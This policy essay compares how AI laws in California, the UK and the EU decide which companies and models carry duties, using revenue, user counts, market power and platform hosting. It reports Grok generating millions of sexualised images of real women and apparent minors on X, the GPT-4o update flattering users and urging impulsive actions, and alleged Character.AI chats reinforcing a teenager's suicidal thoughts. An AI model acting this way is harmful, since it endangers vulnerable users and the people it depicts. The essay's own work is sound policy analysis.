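Revenue does best on these standards, but the standards don't consider how closely a measure relates to harm. A specialist company that charges 3,000 customers $200,000 each earns $600 million, while a free image app with 50 million users may earn almost nothing. The app exposes far more people to its mistakes, but only the specialist company would exceed SB 53's revenue threshold.

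A company's revenue can also stay high after its AI product fails, because the test includes revenue from its other businesses. A user threshold would stop covering a product that people no longer used, provided the law counted users over a short enough period.

Better checks could make user numbers more useful. In September 2026 California passed two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. From 2029 only registered auditors may assess the internal controls that companies need to comply with state law on AI. These auditors could check how a company removes duplicate accounts or short visits from its user count. For now, there is little reason to pay for such checks in California, because the only user threshold left in the Transparency Act is 2 million for large platforms, and most of them are far above it.

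### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made the fullest case for regulating companies in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They argued that the largest risks may come from what a developer does across many models, including its research, security and internal use of models. They preferred triggers based on measures such as a company's yearly spending on AI research and development, rather than the compute used for one model. A company can change how it trains a model within months, but becoming a leading developer without spending a lot is much harder.

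Anthropic's disclosure strengthens this argument. A company-based rule would cover a developer's efficient models as well as its larger ones, and nobody would have to recount compute after each update. It could also exempt a university that trained one large model but had no plans to build more.

The usual objection to regulating by company size is that a small firm such as DeepSeek can build a very influential model. Also, if a large developer publishes a model's parameters, a small company can copy the model, remove the safeguards and offer the result without passing any revenue or spending threshold.

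Some duties have to apply to a particular model. A company can protect all its models with one security team, but it has to test each model individually for the ability to design a virus. A sensible division would use spending or revenue to decide which companies need security and incident reporting, and capability tests to decide which models need close examination before release. Reach could then determine how much monitoring a product needs after release. SB 53 partly follows this division, with publishing duties for the company's framework and separate ones for each frontier model.

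### Could federal law replace the state thresholds?

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's and New York's thresholds would stay in force unless a court struck them down or Congress overrode them.

Federal proposals differed on how strong national rules should be. In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, which would depend on what a model can do, not on its compute or number of users. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He fears that Anthropic's version could prevent stronger regulation later.

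SB 53 already lets California's emergency services office allow developers to report incidents under an equivalent federal system instead of the state's. It also requires the Department of Technology to follow a federal definition, as far as that fits the law's purposes, when it recommends changes to terms such as "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". If Congress set its threshold at 10^25 operations, California might therefore lower its own, but state legislators would have to pass the change.

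## Market power as a trigger: Google's AI search features in the United Kingdom and the EU's gatekeeper rules

California's SB 53 uses revenue to decide which AI developers have heavier duties, whereas British competition law uses it only to exclude smaller firms. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) then assesses how much power a larger firm has in a particular activity, which depends on how many customers it has and whether they have good alternatives. In October 2025 the CMA decided that Google had such power in web search, and its decision covered the AI products AI Overviews and AI Mode.

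### Turnover first, then market power

Under a 2024 Act, the CMA can give a firm "strategic market status" in a digital activity such as search. To qualify, the firm's group must have a yearly turnover across all its businesses above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. Google's parent, Alphabet, had a worldwide turnover of £273.8 billion in 2024, according to the CMA's *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (2025).

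The CMA must then show that the firm has both "substantial and entrenched" market power and a position of strategic significance. It must assess market power over at least the next five years. A firm's large size, or a large number of businesses that rely on it, can establish strategic significance but not market power. When the government designed the law, it reasoned that having many users "does not in itself indicate a competition problem".

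Google had handled more than 90% of UK queries to general search engines for at least 15 years, while Bing had less than 5%. The CMA also found that competitors would struggle to catch up because Google pays Apple to make Google the default search engine, holds far more data on what people search for, and controls Chrome and Android, which many people use to reach a search engine. The CMA estimated that Google's UK search business earned at least £3 billion to £4 billion more in 2024 than a normal return on its capital.

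Google replied that the CMA had underrated AI assistants, which were growing fast and attracting huge investment. ChatGPT alone received between 1 and 2 billion UK queries in June 2025. But queries to all the main assistants together came to only 5–10% of Google Search's volume. Even if every one of them counted as a search, there would be at most 10 of them and about 11 searches on other engines for every 100 on Google, which would leave Google with about 83%. (This treats one prompt as one search, although a prompt can replace several.)

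These figures are strong evidence about 2025 but weaker evidence about the following five years. The CMA accepted that the future of AI assistants was highly uncertain, but thought Google could protect its position by adding AI to products people already used. Google complained that the CMA had in effect presumed Google's power would last. The CMA denied this. It can revoke the status early if the market changes.

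### Why AI Overviews are covered and Gemini is not

AI Overviews are the summaries above Google's search results, and AI Mode is a tab in Google Search that answers questions with AI. Both run on Google's search technology. Google agreed that they were part of search, and nobody who responded to the CMA's consultations wanted to exclude them. Excluding them would have let Google move much of its search business outside the rules by replacing links with summaries.

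Gemini, Google's AI assistant, was a harder case. For a minority of prompts, it sends queries to Google Search and uses the results to improve its answer, a process called "grounding". The CMA concluded that this makes Gemini a user of Google Search rather than part of it. In a survey for the CMA, only 5% to 9% of consumers used AI assistants frequently or most often for search tasks such as finding a product or a simple fact. Queries to Gemini came to less than 1% of Google Search's volume.

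The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *KGI Comments on SMS Investigation into Google's General Search Services* (2025) raised concerns about treating Gemini as a regular user of Search and pointed out that Google could easily change several of the features the CMA relied on. The objection is fair because a separate app and a paid subscription are business choices, and the CMA itself found that Gemini can benefit from Google Search and Android in ways that rival assistants cannot. Low usage is a better reason to leave Gemini out, but usage figures can quickly go out of date.

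The CMA might add Gemini to its existing decision if more people used it for search, if its uses changed or if Google tied it more closely to Search. It promised to hold a public consultation first. Google wanted the CMA to reopen the question only if key facts changed, for example if Gemini shared Search's branding and became the leading assistant, but the CMA refused this limit. The CMA could add only Gemini's search uses to the existing decision, and would need a new investigation to give Google strategic market status in AI assistants generally.

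### Publishers' control over their content

Strategic market status imposes no duties by itself. The CMA must consult on each "conduct requirement" and show that it is proportionate. The most important one for AI, imposed on 3 June 2026, protects publishers, which here means anyone who puts content on the web.

News publishers can hardly leave Google Search to avoid AI Overviews, because they would lose too many readers. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) therefore requires Google to give publishers effective controls over the use of their search content in generative AI. Google must also explain how it uses that content, show publishers how people engage with it in AI search features, and take reasonable steps to credit it accurately and let users reach it. Google may not penalise sites that opt out, for example by ranking them lower, according to the CMA's short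 summary, *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026). Google had until 3 December 2026 to comply, and three more months to provide controls over individual pages.

The requirement extends to generative AI services outside search, including Gemini. Some of the duties that follow the original decision can therefore still apply to a product the decision left out. The Act allows the CMA to act when a firm uses its power in one activity to gain an advantage in another.

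Google will offer the opt-out controls worldwide, according to *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026). The controls may have only a modest effect. If one recipe site opts out, Google can summarise another site's recipe, and the first site may lose its credit in the summary without gaining readers. Opting out probably works best for publishers whose content is hard to replace.

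In June, the CMA also required Google to rank ordinary search results fairly and to let people transfer their search data to other services (Saran, 2026, *CMA puts in place fair ranking measures on Google Search*). In November, it was still considering a rule on users' choice of search engine (Wraight, 2026, *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule*).

### The EU's gatekeeper thresholds

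The EU's Digital Markets Act relies more on numbers. It applies to "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and consumers. The Act presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it offers a listed type of service in at least three EU countries and passes all of these tests:

| Test | Level | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Money | EU turnover of €7.5 billion, or a market value of €75 billion | Each of the last three years for turnover; last year's average for value |
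| End users in the EU | 45 million a month | Each of the last three years |
| Business users in the EU | 10,000 a year | Each of the last three years |

A company that meets the thresholds must notify the Commission, but can argue that it is still not a gatekeeper. Microsoft did this successfully for Bing in 2024. The Commission can also designate a company that falls below the thresholds, after a market investigation. Once designated, a company has six months to comply with a fixed set of duties, whereas in the UK each duty needs its own decision. For example, an EU gatekeeper must not favour its own products in rankings, and a search gatekeeper must share certain search data with competing search engines on fair terms.

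Annex XIII of the AI Act uses the same figure of 10,000 business users as the Digital Markets Act but drops the tests that go with it. In the Digital Markets Act, the figure helps to identify companies that stand between businesses and consumers, so it makes sense only alongside the 45 million consumers those businesses want to reach. Annex XIII also counts only registered business users, whereas the Digital Markets Act counts every business whose website is in a search engine's index, so almost any general search engine meets the threshold. Under that rule, a bakery that appears in ChatGPT's search results could count even if it has never opened an OpenAI account.

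### How AI can fall under the Digital Markets Act

The Act covers only ten types of service, including search engines, browsers, virtual assistants and cloud computing. Generative AI is not one of them, because lawmakers adopted the Act in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release. The Commission can investigate whether to add a type of service, but the Parliament and the Council would have to change the law.

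The Act covers AI more easily when it is built into a listed service. Google is already a gatekeeper for search, so its duties can extend to AI answers inside Google Search. ICLE, a law and economics think tank, points out that a new company's standalone AI app can stay outside the Act however important it becomes, unless it fits a listed category. This gap is smaller if regulators interpret the categories broadly. For example, a virtual assistant is defined as software that responds to requests and gives access to other services or controls connected devices, which might include a chatbot that books restaurants but would exclude one that only writes essays.

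The Commission left the list unchanged in its first review of the Act, published in April 2026. According to Slaughter and May's *Digital Markets Act cloud services and AI in focus*, the Commission promised to assess as a priority whether to treat some AI services as virtual assistants and whether to investigate adding AI as a new category. That postpones the decision, but trying the existing categories before changing the law is reasonable.

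The Act could also reach AI through cloud computing, since many companies rent both computing power and AI models from cloud providers. In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure, along with a broader one into whether the Act's duties suit cloud computing. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) sets out the provisional view that both should be designated because they are the EU's two largest cloud services and important gateways, even though neither meets the numerical thresholds. One likely reason they miss the thresholds is that a cloud service's direct customers are mostly companies, so people who use an app hosted on AWS may not count as AWS's users.

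*EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission planned to decide in November whether to designate AWS and Azure. *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) reported that the Commission had not announced a decision by 6 December, but that unnamed sources expected it to designate both.

The Commission's decisions on Bing and two cloud services, AWS and Azure, show how market impact differs from user numbers. The Commission decided that Bing was not an important gateway even though it passed the thresholds, and provisionally decided that AWS and Azure were important gateways even though they fell short of them.

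### Could OpenAI become a gatekeeper?

Vermeulen and Lemoine are right that OpenAI could become a gatekeeper through the search engine category if it meets the other tests. The Digital Markets Act defines a search engine in almost the same words as the Digital Services Act, but requires only a "digital service", not an "intermediary service". OpenAI therefore could not rely on the argument that ChatGPT is not an intermediary because it writes its own answers.

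OpenAI easily passes the market-value test, since investors valued it at $500 billion in October 2025. The three-year requirement is harder to meet because ChatGPT search launched only in October 2024. It had enough EU users from April to September 2025 to bring the whole year's average above 45 million. If the Commission counts only search users, the first three qualifying years would be 2025, 2026 and 2027, so the presumption could not apply before 2028.

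The Commission could act earlier through a market investigation, as it did for cloud services. It would have to show that businesses need ChatGPT to reach customers and that OpenAI's position is entrenched or soon will be. The evidence on the first point is mixed. ChatGPT carries advertisements and has more EU search users than Bing, but chatbots send far fewer visitors to websites than traditional search engines do. If people start buying directly inside ChatGPT, visits will become a weaker measure of how much businesses depend on it.

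Calling OpenAI's position entrenched is also awkward, because the CMA has treated ChatGPT as an emerging threat to Google. Heavy duties on OpenAI could protect Google. A gatekeeper designation is therefore legally possible but looks unlikely before 2028 unless ChatGPT becomes a major route for businesses to reach customers.

### When market impact is a reason for safety duties

The British and EU rules address dependence on a powerful company, the exclusion of competitors and a company's preference for its own products, but they mostly do not address unsafe answers. If an AI Overview repeated a wrong medicine dose from a website that had agreed to the use of its content, and credited the site correctly, Google could be meeting all its duties to publishers even if a patient took that dose. Google could also break the rules without putting anyone in danger, for example by ranking its own shopping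 service above a better one.

Market impact becomes a safety matter when many organisations could fail together because they share a supplier. Suppose 10,000 clinics use AI to sort patients' messages, and each supplier has a 1% chance per year of releasing an update that marks urgent messages as routine. On average, 100 clinics a year are affected whether they all use one supplier or are spread evenly across 100. If they are spread across 100, a typical failure affects 100 clinics, and patients can go elsewhere. A single supplier would have no such failure in most years, but when it did, all 10,000 clinics would be affected at once.

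The EU's cloud investigations followed several major outages, according to The Next Web's *The EU is about to declare AWS and Azure gatekeepers*. Gatekeeper duties that make it easier to switch suppliers could reduce the risk from outages, but they would not require suppliers to test their updates or warn customers about them. In finance, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act addresses the risk more directly by letting regulators supervise technology suppliers they consider critical, based partly on how hard those suppliers would be for banks to replace.

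Similar duties for AI models could include reporting outages, introducing updates gradually and keeping the previous version available. A count of 10,000 business users is a poor way to decide which providers should have these duties. If 10,000 marketing agencies lose a writing tool for a day, the harm is small, but if 40 electricity companies lose access to the same model, the result could be a blackout. A regulator would need to know what customers use the model for, how quickly they could replace it and whether they have a backup.

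Market power is a much weaker reason to require developers to prevent model theft or the misuse of dangerous capabilities. A model that can help design a weapon is no safer if its developer has only 2% of the market. More competition could even make theft harder to prevent, because five companies with equally capable models would all have to protect them.

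## Grok on X: obligations that come from the host platform

British competition rules cover Google's AI Overviews because the feature is part of a search engine that already had special status. The EU's Digital Services Act treats AI features on large platforms similarly. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, which also owned the social network X when Grok began altering photos there in late 2025. The European Commission had already designated X as a very large online platform, so X had to assess and reduce the risks of Grok's image tool there, regardless of the tool's training compute or user numbers.

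### Counting the images

On 29 December 2025 X introduced a feature that let users alter photos of real people, according to The Independent. Many people used it to make pictures of women, and some of children, in underwear, swimwear or sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly from its own account. In the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

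The newspaper and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, each estimated how many of these images were sexualised. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covers a slightly earlier period.

| Who | What they examined | How | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 525,000 images from 1–7 January | Two AI models, with manual checks of some images | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million in nine days |
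| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000 from about 11 days | AI-assisted classification | 65% were sexualised images of adults or children, or 3 million in total |
| AI Forensics | 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January | An AI model judged apparent age | 53% showed people in minimal clothing, and 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |

In a random sample of 20,000, sampling error would change CCDH's 65% by less than one percentage point. The definition of "sexualised" affects the figure far more. CCDH counted images of anyone in revealing clothing, such as swimwear, and did not examine the original photos or determine consent, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. A picture that an adult requested of themselves in a swimsuit would count. The three million figure estimates the number of sexualised images and does not measure how many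 were illegal or how many people were victims.

CCDH's estimate of about 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise, because it is based on only 101 such images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. CCDH's definition is also broader than the legal one, so some writers overstate the finding when they describe the figure as a minimum number of child abuse images.

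X limited Grok's image creation to paying users on 8 or 9 January, which greatly reduced the number of images. On 14 January it announced that nobody could use Grok's X account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored such requests, although it still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not apply to Grok's separate app and website.

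### The Commission's case against X

X already had the same duties to assess and reduce systemic risks that OpenAI will have for ChatGPT from January 2027. These duties include assessing the risks before introducing any feature likely to have a critical impact.

The Commission opened its case on 26 January 2026, four weeks after the feature appeared. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of illegal content, gender-based violence, and harm to physical and mental well-being. It is also examining whether X sent it a risk report on Grok's functions before deploying them. At the same time, the Commission extended an investigation from December 2023 into how X recommends posts.

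The investigation was still open on 3 December 2026, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). None of the three annual risk reports X had published by then mentioned Grok as a possible risk, although X has used Grok in various ways since 2024. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because Grok is either part of X's service or a "related system", the same term that might bring ChatGPT's chat function under the Act. The argument seems clearly right for the image tool on X, where Grok received requests, answered them from an X account and published the images. The case for including the separate app is weaker, because a private image made there may never appear on X.

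X's reports also show a weakness in obligations that come from the host platform. X can hardly dispute that it is very large, but it writes its own assessment and can leave a feature out. An outside auditor or the Commission then has to notice the omission.

In principle, this trigger avoids the ten-month delay in ChatGPT's designation, because X had to assess a risky new feature before releasing it. But Grok made most of the images counted above before the Commission opened its case. The Commission can impose interim measures during an investigation, according to The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*, but it would have had to do so within days to prevent much of the harm.

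A separate court case may affect how firmly the Commission acts. X is challenging a €120 million fine from December 2025 that does not concern Grok. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X.

### How distribution changes the harm

Hacker and colleagues distinguish four levels at which AI can cause systemic harm. The first is a single model that many products rely on, so its bias can affect hiring and lending at once. The second is a group of models that fail together, as when trading systems built on similar data all sell in a crisis. The third is AI built into a large platform, and the fourth is AI built into an institution such as a police force, where it can entrench past discrimination.

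They call Grok on X a nearly perfect example of the third level. The model made the images, but X supplied the photos, the audience and a way to spread the results, and X also showed each viewer what the tool could do.

The same model can lead to more abusive images on a platform than in a private app, because people who see an image may make another. Suppose users make 1,000 abusive images. In a private app, where nobody else sees them, the total stays at 1,000. On a platform where 500 people see each image and one viewer in 1,000 makes another, each image leads to half an image more on average, and the total grows towards 2,000 (1,000 + 500 + 250 and so on). If the platform's recommendations double the audience to 1,000 viewers per image, each image leads to one more on average, and the total keeps growing.

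The 14-fold rise in Grok's output fits this pattern but doesn't prove it. X had just introduced the editing feature, and Musk, who has a very large following, had shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. Either could have caused much of the increase even if ordinary users weren't copying each other.

Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual content, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to researchers cited by Conger and colleagues. Grok posted about 40 times as many sexualised images of women in nine days, though the totals are not directly comparable because videos take more effort to make than images.

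Hacker and colleagues also look for harm that exceeds the sum of individual injuries and is hard to reverse. Harm on X can meet both criteria. A woman who sees what strangers have done to other women's photos may stop posting her own, even if nobody has targeted her. X can delete a post, but not the copies people have saved.

### Which law comes first?

Grok on X falls under both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. Recital 118 of the AI Act is meant to avoid duplicate work when a model is embedded in a designated platform or search engine. It presumes that assessments under the Digital Services Act satisfy the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant systemic risks not covered by the Digital Services Act "emerge and are identified" in the model.

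If being subject to platform law were enough for the presumption, xAI could benefit from assessments in which X never mentioned Grok. A better reading is that the presumption applies only to risks the platform has actually assessed. It should also exclude duties with no real counterpart in platform law, such as protecting a model's parameters from theft. This reading is possible because a recital cannot override the Act's articles.

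Hacker and colleagues would accept priority for platform law only if the risk assessment covered Grok and X together. X would have to assess how Grok changes the platform's risks, how the platform changes Grok's, and which risks arise only from combining them. A test of Grok in isolation might measure how often it refuses to undress someone in a photo. A combined assessment would also measure how many people see the images it produces when it doesn't refuse, and how quickly X removes them.

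The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amends Article 75 of the AI Act to make the AI Office exclusively responsible for supervising two groups of AI systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company or corporate group that made the model, with exceptions such as some systems used by police and banks. The second is systems that "constitute or that are integrated into" a designated platform or search engine.

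Recital 32 of the regulation justifies the second group partly by the reach of these services. Unlike the triggers in earlier sections, reach here changes who supervises but not the AI Act's duties. If a start-up's image tool ran inside X, the AI Office would supervise the start-up because X is large, even if hardly anyone used the tool.

Under the same recital, the assessment, risk reduction and audit required by platform law are the "first point of entry" for checking such a system, but the AI Office can still investigate and punish breaches of the AI Act afterwards. This division is more useful than recital 118's presumption because a poor platform report does not prevent a later case.

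The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to a system, order a company to keep its data and impose fines. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to force compliance. However, recital 32 allows officials to use information from a Digital Services Act case to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. Although the Commission enforces both laws, officials might therefore have to ask X again for documents it supplied in the Digital Services Act case before using them in an AI Act case about the same images.

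The detailed procedure was still a draft in November 2026. It covers companies' access to the case file and the time limits for enforcement, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*. The institute, which campaigns on AI risks, broadly supported the draft but wanted more protection for outsiders who give the Commission information. The Grok case supports that request, because researchers who expect a lawsuit may withhold evidence. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its earlier research on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January.

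### The same tool outside X

The trigger depends on where the tool runs, so similar tools can have very different obligations.

| Where the image tool runs | Platform-law risk duties? | Who supervises the tool's maker under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Grok inside X | Yes, for X | AI Office |
| Grok's own app | No, unless it is a related system or the Commission designates it | AI Office, because xAI makes both model and app |
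| Another company's tool inside X | Yes, for X | AI Office |
| A small site using another company's model | No | Usually a national authority |

Grok's app could in theory qualify as a search engine, as ChatGPT did, but it would need 45 million EU users. Vergnolle cites an estimate of 83.5 million monthly Grok users worldwide in late 2025. Even if all of them used the app, more than half would have to be in the EU for it to qualify.

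Private tools can still cause severe harm. The Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove online child abuse images, found that people had used the Grok app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*.

An AI Act ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 fills part of this gap and applies regardless of how many users a system has. Companies may not offer an AI system intended to make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. They also may not offer a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material if it lacks reasonable safeguards, such as filters and abuse detection.

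For adults, the ban covers only realistic images that show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, so many of the bikini pictures in CCDH's three million would fall outside it. X's duties cover more kinds of harm, including gender-based violence and harm to mental well-being, even where an individual image is legal. That difference is a reason to have both, as is the ban's application to more tools. But Vergnolle is right to ask whether new rules will achieve much if the Commission doesn't enforce the old ones.

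Small sites are also hard to police. Nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites were still accessible in the EU just after the ban began, according to *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026). That is too early to judge the ban, but it helps explain why the Commission turned to large hosts again. Benton (2026) reported in *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* that the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta that same day how they stop such apps from spreading on their platforms. An app store can remove an app that has only a few thousand users, but it can do much less about a website that people find through a private message.

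### Little-used features on large platforms

Suppose a platform with 100 million EU users adds an AI tool for birthday cards, and 5,000 people try it. The platform's duties cover the tool, although an independent site with the same tool and the same 5,000 users would have no such duties. The extra burden should be small, even though covering such a minor tool looks excessive. The yearly assessment can deal with a harmless tool in a few lines, and only a feature likely to have a critical impact needs a separate assessment before release.

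Including small features also prevents a platform from easily avoiding obligations by restricting access to a feature. When X limited Grok's image creation to paying customers, far fewer people could use it on X. A threshold based on the tool's own users might then have stopped applying, even if the remaining users were the most determined to misuse it.

Deciding which new features are likely to have a critical impact is harder, since the platform makes that judgment first. Current use is a poor guide, because a feature with 5,000 users can have five million within a week if the platform promotes it. The Commission could require platforms to list every AI feature in their yearly reports, with its number of users and the reason for any decision not to assess it further. If X had left Grok off such a list, the omission would have been obvious before anyone used Grok to make an image.

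## Chatbots and users in distress: rare harms among very many users

Researchers could count Grok's images because Grok posted them publicly, but conversations with ChatGPT are private, so the broadest figures on users in distress come from OpenAI. In October 2025 the company estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had 800 million weekly users, so the estimate implies about 1.2 million people a week.

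### How OpenAI made the estimate

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes detailed guides to the signs of distress. Outside mental health experts reviewed the definitions in these guides. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that the company's safety team analysed a statistical sample of conversations after OpenAI released its GPT-5 model in August 2025. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people belong to more than one group, so adding the percentages would count them twice.

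OpenAI calls this an initial analysis and warns that the figures may change materially. The main difficulty is false alarms. Suppose 100,000 people use a chatbot in a week and 100 of them discuss suicide plans. A detection system finds 80 of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users, or about 10 people. The resulting estimate is 0.09%, close to the true 0.1%. If the system wrongly flags one in 1,000 instead, or about 100 people, the estimate doubles to 0.18%. OpenAI did not publish its system's error rates with the estimate, so outsiders cannot tell whether 0.15% is too high or too low.

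The estimate also covers only one week. If the same 1.2 million people were affected every week, the yearly total would be 1.2 million. If they were different people each week, it would be about 62 million.

### Did ChatGPT cause the distress?

The estimate does not show whether ChatGPT makes users' distress better or worse. As OpenAI points out, emotional distress exists in every society, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have some who are distressed. Suppose 0.2% of people make suicide plans in a given week, with or without a chatbot, and three in four of them mention it to ChatGPT. OpenAI would find a rate of 0.15% even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. It could find the same rate if ChatGPT had worsened the distress of many of those people, or if it had talked some of them out of their plans.

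Estimating the harm requires knowing how often ChatGPT answers badly and how often a bad answer makes things worse. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reports that ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help 9% of the time. Multiplying that rate by 1.2 million to get 108,000 people a week would be a mistake, because the 9% appears to come from a test on conversations OpenAI chose as likely to produce bad answers. The company says that error rates in such tests do not represent ordinary use.

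OpenAI has since published higher user numbers but apparently no new rate. *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, 2026) gives more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, and OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* gives 1.2 billion users in October. At the 2025 rate, 1.2 billion weekly users would mean 1.8 million people a week. The real number could be quite different, because the models and how people use them have changed.

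### Small services with high rates

The number of people affected is the number of users multiplied by the rate:

affected people = users × rate

The middle row of this table uses OpenAI's estimate for suicidal planning. The other two rates are hypothetical.

| Weekly rate | 1 million users | 45 million users | 1 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015% | 150 | 6,750 | 150,000 |
| 0.15% | 1,500 | 67,500 | 1,500,000 |
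| 1.5% | 15,000 | 675,000 | 15,000,000 |

A user threshold can miss the services with the most people affected unless the same share of users is affected on every service. If 1.5% of an app's 1 million users are affected, that is 15,000 people, more than twice as many as on a service with 45 million users where 0.015% are affected. The Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million users would cover only the larger service.

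A small online marketplace would rarely cause as much total harm as a large one, even if it harmed a higher share of its users. It is easier to imagine a small companion app that attracts lonely teenagers causing as much harm as a widely used office assistant, because their rates of harm could differ much more.

### Character.AI

Character.AI offers chatbots that play characters, including cartoon figures and supposed therapists. It has more than 20 million monthly active users, according to a court filing by state attorneys general described in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Even if all of them were in the EU, that would be far below the EU's threshold of 45 million, and the company's models are far from the largest. It would easily exceed China's threshold of 100,000 monthly users for human-like chatbots.

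Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) reports that Character.AI has more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The true number of minors may be higher, since children can give a false age. No rate comparable to OpenAI's appears to be public for Character.AI. A service with 20 million users would need a rate of 6% to have 1.2 million people affected, the number OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT.

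In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). A wrongful death lawsuit that year alleged that the company's chatbots drew a child into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship, reinforced his suicidal thoughts and contributed to his death, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

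Character.AI, its two founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and four others (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). Google had rehired both founders (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The settlements covered lawsuits in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas and still needed court approval at the time (AFP, 2026, *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*). The claim that the chatbots caused a death remains an allegation, because a settlement is not a finding of causation. The states' investigation likewise identified only "potential" violations of consumer protection and privacy law.

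Character.AI decided in late 2025 to remove open-ended chat for teenagers, and filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. A coalition of 40 attorneys general told the court that the company's limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them.

The company planned to auction the business, including users' private chats, on 1 December. Forty-two attorneys general opposed the sale, and the only bidder the company had disclosed was a firm set up one day before it was selected, according to Constantin (2026), *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*. This is a problem for any duty that depends on current use. If a buyer closed the service, it would have no monthly users, but the buyer would still hold millions of intimate conversations.

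### The flattering GPT-4o update

One change to a model in a service as large as ChatGPT can reach hundreds of millions of people within days. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

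OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal could reward flattery. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

Before release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who liked it and were more likely to come back every day, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that the model felt wrong, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it anyway. The company changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began a full rollback the next day. The rollback restored a March version that, according to chief executive Sam Altman, was also too flattering. In August, OpenAI replaced that version as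 the default with GPT-5, which was less likely to validate users.

Even a well-run small trial would probably miss a rare harm. Suppose an update causes a mental health crisis in one user in 100,000. A trial with 10,000 users has about a 90% chance of finding no cases, but releasing the update to 500 million people would cause 5,000 crises. Very large services therefore have a reason to release updates in stages and watch for signs of distress at each stage. Yearly risk assessments are too infrequent to catch an update that is live for only four days.

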